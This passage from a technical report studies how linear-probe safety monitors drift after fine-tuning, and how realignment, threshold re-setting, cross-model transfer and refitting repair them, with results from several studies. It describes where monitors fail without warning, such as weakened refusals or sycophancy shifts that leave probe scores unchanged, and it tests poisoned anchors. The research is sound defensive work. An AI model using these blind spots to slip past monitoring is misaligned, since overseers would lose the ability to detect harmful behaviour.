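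Ridge can stretch, shrink and shear the activations, so it usually fits the anchors more closely. Procrustes preserves lengths and angles, but this restriction may matter little. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) found that a rotation between unrelated language models kept 92% of an unrestricted linear map's power to steer a model's output.

The two maps also differ on directions that the anchors don't cover. After centring, 1,000 anchors span at most 999 of 4,096 directions. Ridge sends any movement along the rest to zero. The Procrustes formula leaves the rotation there undetermined, so Shire and Kim take the orthogonal map closest to the identity. This is a sensible choice for a model's own successor, because most coordinates keep roughly their old meaning.

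### Folding the map into the probe

The monitor doesn't have to apply the map separately to each activation. Write the frozen probe's score as s = a·h + c, where a already includes the input scaling. If M is either map, the score of a mapped activation is

s = a′·h + c′, with a′ = Ma and c′ = c + a·μ_old − a′·μ_new

The realigned probe is therefore another linear probe and takes the same compute to run. It needs the new constant c′, because keeping c would shift every score by the same amount. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes the same correction when it moves a classifier from one network to another.

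For ridge, the new weights work out as

a′ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Ya)

Here Ya lists the old probe's scores on the anchors, apart from a constant, so ridge realignment is the same as training a new probe to predict those scores. The full map may have nearly 17 million entries, but a single probe needs only 4,096 weights from it.

### How ridge moves the alarm rate

In this example, the old model's activations have two coordinates. Benign activations have a mean of 0 on both, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Harmful activations have the same spread but a mean of 3 on the first coordinate. The probe's score is the first coordinate, and the threshold is 2.33. The update rotates all the activations by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example.

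Let the anchors be benign texts and write R for the rotation, so that X = YR. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the old variances, 1 and 9, so that YᵀY = N·D. Then

XᵀY = N·RᵀD

The decomposition has U = Rᵀ and V = I, so Q = Rᵀ, which exactly undoes the update. Ridge with λ = 0.25N gives

M = Rᵀ × diag(1/1.25, 9/9.25) = Rᵀ × diag(0.80, 0.97)

Ridge regression also undoes the rotation, but it shrinks the first coordinate by 20% and the second by 3%. In general, a direction along which the anchors have variance v keeps v/(v + λ/N) of its length.

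| | Benign mean, s.d. | Harmful mean, s.d. | False positives | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| After the update, no repair | 0, 1.7 | 2.6, 1.7 | 9% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Procrustes, old threshold | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Ridge, old threshold | 0, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 | 0.2% | 53% | 0.98 |
| Ridge, threshold re-set to 1.86 | 0, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |

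Ridge regression fully restores the monitor's AUROC, but at the old threshold the monitor catches slightly fewer attacks than it did with no repair. A developer who checked only AUROC would miss this. Choosing a new threshold fixes the problem because every score has shrunk by the same factor.

The penalty is only one reason for the shrinkage, because even without it, a regression's predictions vary less than the quantity they predict. If the new activations account for 64% of the variance in the old scores, the predicted scores have 80% of the old standard deviation. Directions with little variance shrink the most. Alpman and Altun, who mapped between unrelated models, found that ridge regression compressed the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter.

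Procrustes has the opposite weakness. If an update really does make the activations 1.5 times as large, a rotation can't shrink them back. The scores stay too large by the same factor, and the false-positive rate in this example rises to 6%.

### Duan's repair tests

Duan tested repairs in 216 cases, 54 for each of his four monitors, after three kinds of fine-tuning. He arranged the repairs as a ladder, from cheapest to most expensive:

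1. leave the probe alone
2. realign the activations without labels
3. recalibrate the scores
4. train a small classifier on a few labels
5. retrain the probe fully.

Each case used the least demanding step that was good enough. The probe needed no repair in 105 cases, and the other 111 cases (51 privacy, 27 harmfulness, 24 high-stakes and 9 refusal) needed only realignment.

The privacy probes' AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, depending on the update. Realignment brought it back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes' AUROC returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Duan describes the privacy figures as the best label-free results. If he chose the best of several maps by AUROC on the test prompts, those figures are slightly too high.

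He also ran two controls. In one, he replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. In the other, he shuffled the pairs before fitting, so that the new activation for one text went with the old activation for another. Both made the probes much worse than leaving them alone, so the recovery depended on pairing the new and old activations for the same text. Correcting the mean can't explain the recovery either, since that would leave AUROC unchanged.

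The count of 111 successes out of 111 is weaker evidence than the recovered AUROCs, because the rule for success was lenient. A repair passed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. For example, a repair would pass if it raised a probe's AUROC to 0.71 after a fall from 0.95 to 0.69. Taken literally, the rule was so lenient that a typical privacy probe would have passed before any repair, since its AUROC had fallen only to between 0.70 and 0.73.

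The finding that no case needed score calibration also means little, because the rule for success was based on AUROC. The usual calibration methods keep scores in the same order, so they can't raise AUROC and could never have succeeded where realignment failed. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the realigned monitors still raised the right number of alarms.

### False positives after realignment

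Shire and Kim took up that question. Duan does not specify how he fitted his map, so they tried both ridge and Procrustes, using 1,000 stored benign prompts as anchors. They kept the probe and threshold unchanged and counted the tests in which the false-positive rate was too high or too low by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge: off target | Procrustes: off target |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mostly base models turned into chat models | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
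| Phase 2, new chat releases and post-training steps | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Without repair, the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 tests but in only three of the nine Phase 2 tests. Procrustes therefore brought three Phase 1 monitors back within a factor of 1.5. In Phase 2, ridge moved at least six monitors out of that range that would have stayed within it without repair.

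Shire and Kim's results do not contradict Duan's. In every test Shire and Kim ran, AUROC was high both before and after realignment, so there was no lost ranking to recover. Their tests show how realignment affects the alarm rate, but only Duan's show how it affects a damaged ranking. Nobody has yet published both measurements for the same damaged probes.

The errors in the alarm rate probably come from the spread of the scores, as in the worked example. Both maps centre the activations on the stored benign prompts, which restores the average benign score but leaves a change in the spread or in the shape of the upper tail. With Procrustes, the mean and standard deviation of the realigned scores predicted the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. With ridge, they did so in all of the LoRA cases but in only 56% of Phase 1 cases and 63% of Phase 2 cases. After a ridge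 map, it is therefore safer to count alarms directly than to estimate the rate from the mean and standard deviation.

The evidence that shrinkage is the full explanation is mixed. Before an earlier run, Shire and Kim predicted that Procrustes would keep the standard deviation of the scores within 5% of its old value, while ridge would reduce it to between 70% and 95% of that value. This prediction failed, but they also predicted, correctly, that Procrustes would bring the alarm rate closer to its target than ridge in at least five of seven updates.

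Which map works better also depends on the probe and the anchors. In a separate analysis, Shire and Kim used a larger and more varied set of anchors, consisting of the probe's training prompts and 1,000 harmful prompts. Procrustes came closer than ridge to the target rate in six of seven updates with weakly regularised probes, but in only two with their usual, strongly regularised probes. Procrustes may do better with weakly regularised probes because they rely more on low-variance directions, which ridge shrinks most. With these anchors, at the layer they had selected, ridge was no worse than leaving the probe unchanged in any of the seven updates.

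Realignment was hard to sabotage. Shire and Kim replaced up to 1% of the reference prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. This changed the realigned false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, all with ridge. The map depends on all the anchors, whereas a re-set threshold depends on a few of the highest scores. A developer who realigns and then re-sets the threshold still has to protect the prompts used for the re-set.

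### Where realignment falls short

Two anonymous 2026 conference submissions, which Shire and Kim describe, suggest that this mapping has limits. *Fighting the Drift*, the study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B mentioned earlier, also tested label-free alignment, which closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes. In some cases, though, performance with alignment levelled off below the refit probe's, and in others it was worse than the frozen probe's.

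Both failures have plausible explanations. Even a perfect map would only recover the old model's scores, so a refit probe can do better if the update has made harmful and benign prompts easier to separate, as Tsatsos found for several chat and reasoning models. And when the frozen probe has lost almost no performance, errors in the estimated map may outweigh the small loss it was meant to repair.

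*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* studied probes that predict when a model that handles both images and text will make a mistake. Post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores by a similar amount, which preserved their ranking but made the probabilities calculated from them wrong. Re-centring the scores using unlabelled inputs helps when the shift is the same for every input. The submission also proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can give correct probabilities after every possible update.

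If every probe score rises by 1 after an update, the update may have moved the activations without changing how often the model makes mistakes, in which case the operator should subtract 1. Or the model may now make more mistakes, in which case the higher scores are correct. The scores are the same in both cases, so the operator needs labels to tell them apart. Resetting the threshold avoids this problem because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are benign.

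Paired anchors provide more information than scores alone, but they don't solve the problem for monitors that predict behaviour. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, a map that reproduces the old activations also reproduces the old prediction that the model will refuse. Realignment is therefore better suited to monitors that detect what a text contains, such as harmful requests or personal information, than to monitors that predict what the model will do next.

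### When to realign and what to measure afterwards

If only the alarm rate has changed, resetting the threshold is simpler and more reliable than realignment. Realignment makes sense when AUROC has also dropped and the developer lacks the labelled data to refit the probe. This can happen if a privacy rule required the developer to delete the training texts, or if another company trained the probe. The developer still needs some labels to detect the drop, but far fewer than for training. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect the losses seen in Duan's privacy probes.

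Realignment is also attractive when many probes read the same layer. It requires the old model's activations on the anchors, so a developer should save these before retiring the checkpoint. Storing them for 5,000 anchors, with 4,096 coordinates per anchor and two bytes per coordinate, takes about 41 megabytes per layer. Developers can also design the probe for reuse from the start. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that probes built on comparisons with anchor texts kept their performance better after updates than standard probes did.

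After fitting the map, the developer should compare the realigned probe with the frozen one on the labelled prompts, and discard the map unless it clearly improves AUROC. The developer should then reset the threshold on benign prompts that were not anchors. A ridge map fitted to fewer anchors than coordinates can reproduce the anchors' old scores almost perfectly while shrinking the scores of new texts. A threshold set on the anchors would then be too high, and the monitor would miss attacks. Finally, the developer should run the usual checks on fresh benign prompts and on the canary prompts, scoring both sets through the map.

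## Moving a monitor to another layer, model size or model family

A frozen probe usually doesn't work on a model of another size or from another developer. The activations may have the wrong length, and the layer the probe reads may have no obvious counterpart in the new model. Even if the activations have the right length, their coordinates don't correspond to those in the original model, because each model's training starts from different random weights.

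In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos copied probes for multiple-choice trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in both directions. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.97 for probes used on the model they were trained on. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so some copied probes ranked most inputs the wrong way round.

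### The convergence hypothesis

A probe can move between unrelated models only if they arrange their activations in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a common geometry, in which texts that are close together in one model are also close together in another. If so, two models could have completely different coordinates and still differ by little more than a rotation.

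Bakker and Louizos found some direct evidence of a shared geometry. They ran the same anchor texts through different models, hid which text each activation came from, and tried to match the activations using only the distances between them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% expected by chance.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that successful probe transfer shows how a direction performs in the new model, not that the two models' representations are identical. The transferred direction doesn't have to resemble the new model's own direction. In one of Alpman and Altun's tasks, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, yet the transferred probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

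Both models process the same text, so a probe that had only learned a list of alarming words might transfer even if the models had no deeper similarity. Alpman and Altun checked this by training a classifier on word counts alone. On XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, its AUROC was 0.59, while probes carried over from other models reached 0.97.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the new model may still represent the property. Bakker and Louizos moved probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict whether a maths solution would be correct. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.52, but probes trained directly on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.79, so the model's activations contained information about correctness that the transferred probes did not detect.

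Probes may also transfer between models better than steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Sadeghi and Becker moved both between three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using ridge maps fitted to neutral sentences. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect and lost more than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models, because the maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

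### Choosing the layer

The usual way to pair layers is by relative depth, a layer's position as a share of the total. Alpman and Altun use a relative depth of 0.6, which is layer 18 of a 32-layer model and layer 28 of a 48-layer one, counting from zero. They fix the depth in advance because choosing the best layer in the new model would require labels.

The exact depth matters more for some properties than for others. When Alpman and Altun used a depth of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the AUROC of transferred probes for harmful requests fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. For probes that separate true from false answers, it fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 and then tested ten depths in each of their three models. Averaged over three concepts, AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's. They tested each probe on the model it was trained on, so the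 result doesn't show which depth is best for transfer.

Matching layers by relative depth can also fail. *END* (2025) found that probes for detecting irrelevant passages in a prompt worked best at around layers 10 to 15 in both the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80. That is 31–47% of the way through the smaller model but only 13–19% of the way through the larger one. A developer who matched layers by relative depth would have read the larger model at about layers 25 to 38.

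Another way to match layers is to compare their activations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) picked a layer in the smaller model and found the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated most strongly with it. For two Gemma 2 models, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, which are at almost the same relative depth. For two small Pythia models, it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12. This method needs no labels, but it finds the layer that is most similar overall, which may not be the best one for a particular probe.

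A monitor may still work when applied a few layers away from the one it was trained on. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what one layer writes along a direction usually remains for later layers to read. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested probes for a model's preferences at every combination of training layer and test layer. Among layers 26 and later, a probe trained at any layer predicted well at any other. Probes trained on early layers did poorly on late ones, and vice versa. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found broader transfer in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Probes that read the value of a number worked on both near and distant layers, except for the first and last.

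Neither result involves a safety monitor or an alarm threshold. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so a probe that still ranks inputs correctly at another layer would probably need a new threshold there.

### Rotating the probe

Alpman and Altun carry a probe from one model to another with a single rotation. They used six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo) with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which gives 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model. The procedure has four steps:

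1. Run 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension texts, through both models and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
2. Subtract each model's mean activation.
3. Find the orthogonal Procrustes map R that best turns the old model's activations into the new model's.
4. Multiply the old probe's weights by R.

The new weights are

w_new = R w_old

and the monitor applies them directly to the new model's activations. If the old model has 2,560 coordinates and the new one 4,096, R is a table with 4,096 rows and 2,560 columns, so the difference in width is not an obstacle.

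The 600 centred anchors span at most 599 directions. Unrelated models, unlike a model and its successor, have no sensible default mapping for the remaining directions, so the map discards any part of the probe outside that span. Depending on the task, the probe lost 10–30% of its possible alignment with the new model's own direction as a result.

Alpman and Altun first tested mean-difference probes on twelve pairs, then added the other 18. The table compares each transferred probe with one of the same kind trained on the new model. The AUROCs come from the first twelve pairs. All the figures are medians, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the AUROCs.

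| What the probe separates | AUROC, trained on new model | AUROC, transferred | Above-chance AUROC kept, first 12 pairs | Kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe and safe XSTest prompts | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false answers | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

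The transferred truthfulness probe looks worse when compared with the best alternative, a logistic probe trained on the new model. The logistic probe did better than the mean-difference probe, and the transferred probe kept only 74% of the logistic probe's above-chance AUROC.

Percentages of above-chance AUROC also overstate how well probes transfer when AUROC is near 1. If AUROC is converted to the distance between the class means, the transferred probes in the table kept about 98%, 95%, 95% and 82% of the separation. The same conversion lowers Sadeghi and Becker's figures more, from 81–91% to 65–79%.

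The choice of anchors mattered more than their number. Using 20,000 SQuAD sentences instead of 600 raised the average AUROC over the four tasks only from 0.882 to 0.891. In a harder test, Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input, and tested them on another. With 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.78. Using 600 anchors from a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised it to 0.89. Using unlabelled prompts like those the probe would monitor raised it to 0.91, and also raised the truthfulness probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86.

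A developer with probes on several older models can transfer them all to the new model and average them, which partly cancels the different errors each rotation makes. Averaging probes from other families closed 38–46% of the gap between a typical transferred probe and one trained on the new model, excluding tasks and models where there was little or no loss to recover. Alpman and Altun also moved probes in two steps, through a third model. Compared with direct transfer, this typically lost at most about 4% of the above-chance AUROC, but it lost more than half in the worst case. Rotating a probe directly from the model it was trained on is therefore safer.

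### Why a closer fit can give a worse probe

Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with more flexible maps, namely ridge regression, kernel ridge regression (which allows curved relationships) and neural networks. Fit in this table is the average cosine similarity between the mapped and real activations for sentences not used to fit the maps.

| Map | Fit, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
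|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Every alternative fitted better and transferred worse. A shortage of anchors can't be the main reason, since the rotation still led with 20,000.

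Alpman and Altun attribute the problem to how the map is fitted. In activations from 20,000 SQuAD sentences, a quarter of the directions held about 97% of the variance, so a map can score well by predicting those directions accurately and shrinking the rest. But about 20% of the truthfulness probe's squared length, and 40% of the maths probe's, lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression therefore distorts the probes when it shrinks low-variance directions, as described earlier.

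For example, suppose that neutral sentences have a variance of 9 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A ridge map keeps 93% of movement along the first and 12.5% along the second. This shrinkage loses only about 1% of the anchors' total variance. Suppose also that harmful and benign prompts differ by 2 on average along each direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A probe that weights both directions equally separates the classes by 2.8 standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.98. After the ridge map, the probe relies almost entirely on the first direction, whereas a rotation would have kept the two weights in proportion. The separation falls to 2.25 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.94.

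The measured directions are consistent with this explanation. With 20,000 anchors, the rotated probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with the new model's own mean-difference direction, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other maps in the table.

Rescaling can also distort a probe. Alpman and Altun tried a rotation that first rescales every direction to the same variance. It too fitted the anchors better than a plain rotation but transferred worse, scoring 0.85 against the plain rotation's 0.88. Directions with little variance correspond poorly between models, so giving them more weight probably adds noise.

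The rotation's advantage depends on using anchors unrelated to the task. Alpman and Altun also trained a new probe by ridge regression to predict the old probe's scores on the anchors, which is equivalent to ridge realignment for a single probe. With SQuAD sentences as anchors, its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.878 for the rotation. With unlabelled prompts from the task itself, the two scored 0.903 and 0.902. This is presumably because those prompts vary along the directions the probe uses, so the regression shrinks those directions less.

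### Describing inputs by their angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. Their method joins a model's activations from every layer into one long vector g. For each anchor text a_k, it then calculates the angle between the input's vector and the anchor's:

r_k(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_k) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_k)‖) )

In Llama-3.1-8B, g has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates. With 300 anchor texts, the method replaces these coordinates with 300 angles, and the probe is an ordinary logistic regression on those angles. A model of any width and depth gives 300 angles for the same anchors, so the probe can take them as input without modification. The developer only has to run the anchors through the new model once.

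Angles between activations stay the same if all of a model's activations rotate together or grow by the same factor, so using angles removes these arbitrary differences in coordinates. But adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles, because they are measured from the origin. Layers with large activations also dominate the joined vector, and these layers can differ between models.

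The safety tests used prompts from BeaverTails, a curated collection, and Toxic-chat, which comes from real conversations. Each model wrote replies, which a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled safe or unsafe. The probe had to predict that label. Other tests covered trivia questions and whether a maths solution would be correct. The trivia and safety tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the maths test used four with up to 12 billion.

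Bakker and Louizos report both the average result over all source models and the result from a single chosen source. They test each candidate probe on the other models for which they have labels and pick the source whose probe performs best, without using any labels from the new model.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, same model | Average source | Chosen source | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
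| Which answer the model will give | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Which answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Whether a maths solution is correct | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper's headline figure is that transferred probes keep at least 85% of their performance on average across the two safety datasets, with a chosen source. The loss is larger at a fixed false-positive rate. At 10%, detection of unsafe replies fell from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat. Performance fell further when the data changed along with the model. Probes trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.65 on another model's Toxic-chat replies, and probes trained on Toxic-chat had 0.80 on another model's BeaverTails replies.

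Transfer to three newer models was uneven. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.73, so transfer lowered AUROC by just 0.06 for that model. On BeaverTails, the same three models scored 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58, but these results are very uncertain because only 1–5% of the models' replies were unsafe, or about two to ten in a test set of 200.

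### A direct comparison of the two methods

Alpman and Altun, who developed the rotation method, ran the only head-to-head test. They tried both methods on all 30 pairs of models, with the same 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors. The AUROCs cover the four tasks from their main tests, and the detection rates are for unsafe XSTest prompts at a false positive rate of about 5%.

| | Rotation | Angles to anchors |
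|---|---|---|
| AUROC, logistic probe | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| AUROC, mean-difference probe | 0.878 | 0.706 |
| Detection, logistic probe | 51% | 6% |
| Detection, mean-difference probe | 81% | 41% |
| Layers read | 1 | 32–48 |
| Memory for one probe | 7 KB | 148 MB |

For comparison, mean-difference probes trained on the new model detected 86%. An error in reimplementing the rival method is unlikely to explain the gap, since that method's probes reached AUROCs of 0.75–0.98 on the models they were trained on. Scaling each layer's activations to the same norm before concatenating them raised the rival method's AUROC after transfer from 0.712 to 0.735, so differences in layer activation norms between models account for part of the loss.

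The comparison still puts the angle method at a disadvantage. The anchors were SQuAD sentences, which have little to do with harmful requests, whereas Bakker and Louizos normally take theirs from the task's training data. Their results suggest that this matters, because transfer tended to be weaker when the monitored texts were further from the nearest anchor, although the relationship was only moderate. The test also covered every pair of models rather than only those with the best source model. The rotation worked with the same neutral anchors, which is an advantage for a developer who has no others. It is still unknown which method is better with anchors from the task.

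### Small and large models

Bakker and Louizos tested the effect of model size using Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes had to predict which of two answers to a question from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, was correct. Each row shows the model a probe was trained on, and each column shows the model it was used on.

| Trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
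|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

Probes transferred to larger models with almost no loss in performance. The probe trained on the smallest model did much better on the largest model than on its own, probably because the 70B model encodes more of the answers and encodes them more clearly. Probes transferred to the 1B model performed at about chance. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features a small model uses remain informative in a larger one, while probes trained on larger models rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

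Probes can also transfer poorly to a model that does badly on the questions themselves. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose the right answer to only 56% of two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Probes transferred to it from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.46, although a probe trained on Llama 3.2 itself worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it was 0.98. Easy questions probably raise both numbers, so the correlation overstates how much the model's ability matters. Still, the convergence hypothesis would predict this pattern.

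Probes don't always fail when transferred to small models. In Alpman and Altun's tests, XSTest probes transferred to Qwen3-4B, the smallest model with an ordinary design, had a median AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.967 for a probe trained on that model. The XSTest task depends on recognising an unsafe request, which a 4B model can do well, whereas the MMLU task depends on knowing the answer.

Earlier work on model stitching points to the same difference between moving to a larger model and moving to a smaller one. Stitching runs a text through the first layers of one model, maps the resulting activations into a second model and finishes in that model's later layers. Chen and colleagues trained maps in both directions between a small and a large model of the same family, with an added penalty for failing to undo each other. They then sent activations from one model to the other and back,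 and measured how much this raised the first model's error at predicting the next token. For Gemma 2, the error rose by less than 1% when the 2B model's activations passed through the 9B model, and by 13% when the 9B model's activations passed through the 2B model. The larger model can therefore carry nearly everything the smaller one needs, but the smaller model cannot do the same for the larger one.

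Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer only between Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied the smaller model's probe. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. They also moved steering vectors between the two Gemma models to change the language of replies, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also used learned maps to move steering vectors between models, with a separate map for each pair. Steering results are only indirect evidence about monitors, because steering vectors and monitors transferred so differently in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

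The largest model in these tests has 70 billion parameters and appears only in the MMLU experiment, alongside smaller models from its own family. The largest model tested with safety probes is GPT-OSS-20B, and its results were among the weakest. The rotation method has results only for models of up to 12 billion parameters. None of the studies tested a frontier model, so it's unknown how well a safety monitor would transfer to one. The convergence hypothesis suggests that more capable models should be easier to transfer to, but frontier models also differ from the tested models in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether that design caused the failure on maths. Alpman and Altun switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before answering, so their results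 don't cover monitors that read this reasoning.

The AUROC of Alpman and Altun's transferred probes fell to 0.72–0.76 on long documents (about 4,000 tokens) with hidden instructions. A probe trained on short texts and used on the model it was trained on reached only 0.77, so the move between models was probably not the main cause of the drop.

### How many labels a transferred probe is worth

A developer with labelled examples can instead train a probe on the new model. To find out how many labels that takes, Alpman and Altun trained probes on each of the six models with 4 to 64 labelled examples and compared the best of them with a probe rotated from one other model. The last column gives results from two runs of the analysis.

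| Task | Transferred | 4 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels | Labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and safe XSTest prompts | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 4 or fewer; 6 |
| Harmful and benign requests | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 19; 28 |
| True and false answers | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 21; 13 |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.778 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.780 | 57; 53 |

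The counts differ between runs because AUROC rises slowly with more labels, so a small change in either probe greatly changes the number of labels at which their AUROCs cross. Fewer than 60 labels were still enough on every task in both runs. Averaging probes from several models raised the required number to more than 64 for harmful requests and maths problems, but only to between 6 and 27 for the other two tasks.

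Alpman and Altun trained probes on a few labels, with a penalty for moving away from the transferred direction. With up to 16 labels, these probes clearly beat both the transferred probe and the ordinary few-label probe on only one of the four tasks, truthfulness.

Transfer therefore makes most sense in the same situation as realignment, when the developer doesn't have the labelled texts. Alpman and Altun recommend training on the new model whenever the original texts are available. But without labels, a developer can't tell whether the transfer has worked. The maths probes failed on GPT-OSS-20B without any warning sign, and Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work. A reliable check needs several dozen labelled prompts, which on most of these tasks would be enough to train a new probe that performs as well as the transferred one.

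## Retraining a monitor and making the next one last longer

A developer who has labelled prompts can train a new probe on the updated model instead of repairing the old probe. This takes little effort when the labels describe the prompts, but labels that describe the old model's behaviour may no longer be correct.

### What refitting recovers

Duan refitted probes in 42 tests and measured how much of the lost AUROC came back:

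recovery = (refit AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen AUROC)

Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A privacy probe that had fallen from 0.855 to 0.72 would return to about 0.852 at that rate. The monitored signal therefore usually survives fine-tuning, but this result covers only 42 of the main benchmark's 2,520 tests, and a median doesn't show how the worst cases fared.

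Realignment needs no labels and did about as well on this measure, recovering 92–102% of the loss for privacy probes and 99–111% for harmfulness probes. Duan therefore recommends refitting only the monitors that are still degraded after realignment, but a developer who still has the labelled prompts gains little from realigning first. A refit probe's scores are on a new scale, so it needs a new threshold, set on benign prompts from outside the training set.

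### When the correct labels change

Some monitors predict what the model will do, so an update can change the correct label for the same prompt. Alpman and Altun studied this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. They labelled a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's stated opinion. They used prompts covering 32 claims and labelled them separately for each of four models.

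Probes moved from one model to another did badly on this task. The AUROC of mean-difference probes was 0.78 on the model they were trained on and 0.71 after transfer. For logistic probes it was 0.82 and 0.62. Part of the loss arose because the models gave in to the user on different prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

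If two models each give in on half the prompts, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.26 means their labels agree on 63% of prompts. A probe that reproduced the old model's labels perfectly would then have an AUROC of only 0.63 on the new model.

On shared prompts where the user's opinion went against the model's answer, disagreement between the labels accounted for 98% of the mean-difference probes' loss. Over all 300 prompts, it accounted for 31%, and the rest arose because the probe's direction transferred poorly. These results came from separate models, and successive versions of one model may agree more often.

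No repair that works without labels can detect such a change. Suppose a monitor reads layer 12 and a developer prepares two updates that leave the first twelve layers unchanged. One makes the model give in to users more often, and the other less often. The two updated models have the same activations at layer 12, so they also have the same probe scores, anchor activations and false-positive rate on stored prompts. Any repair that uses only these quantities produces the same monitor for both models, even though their correct labels differ.

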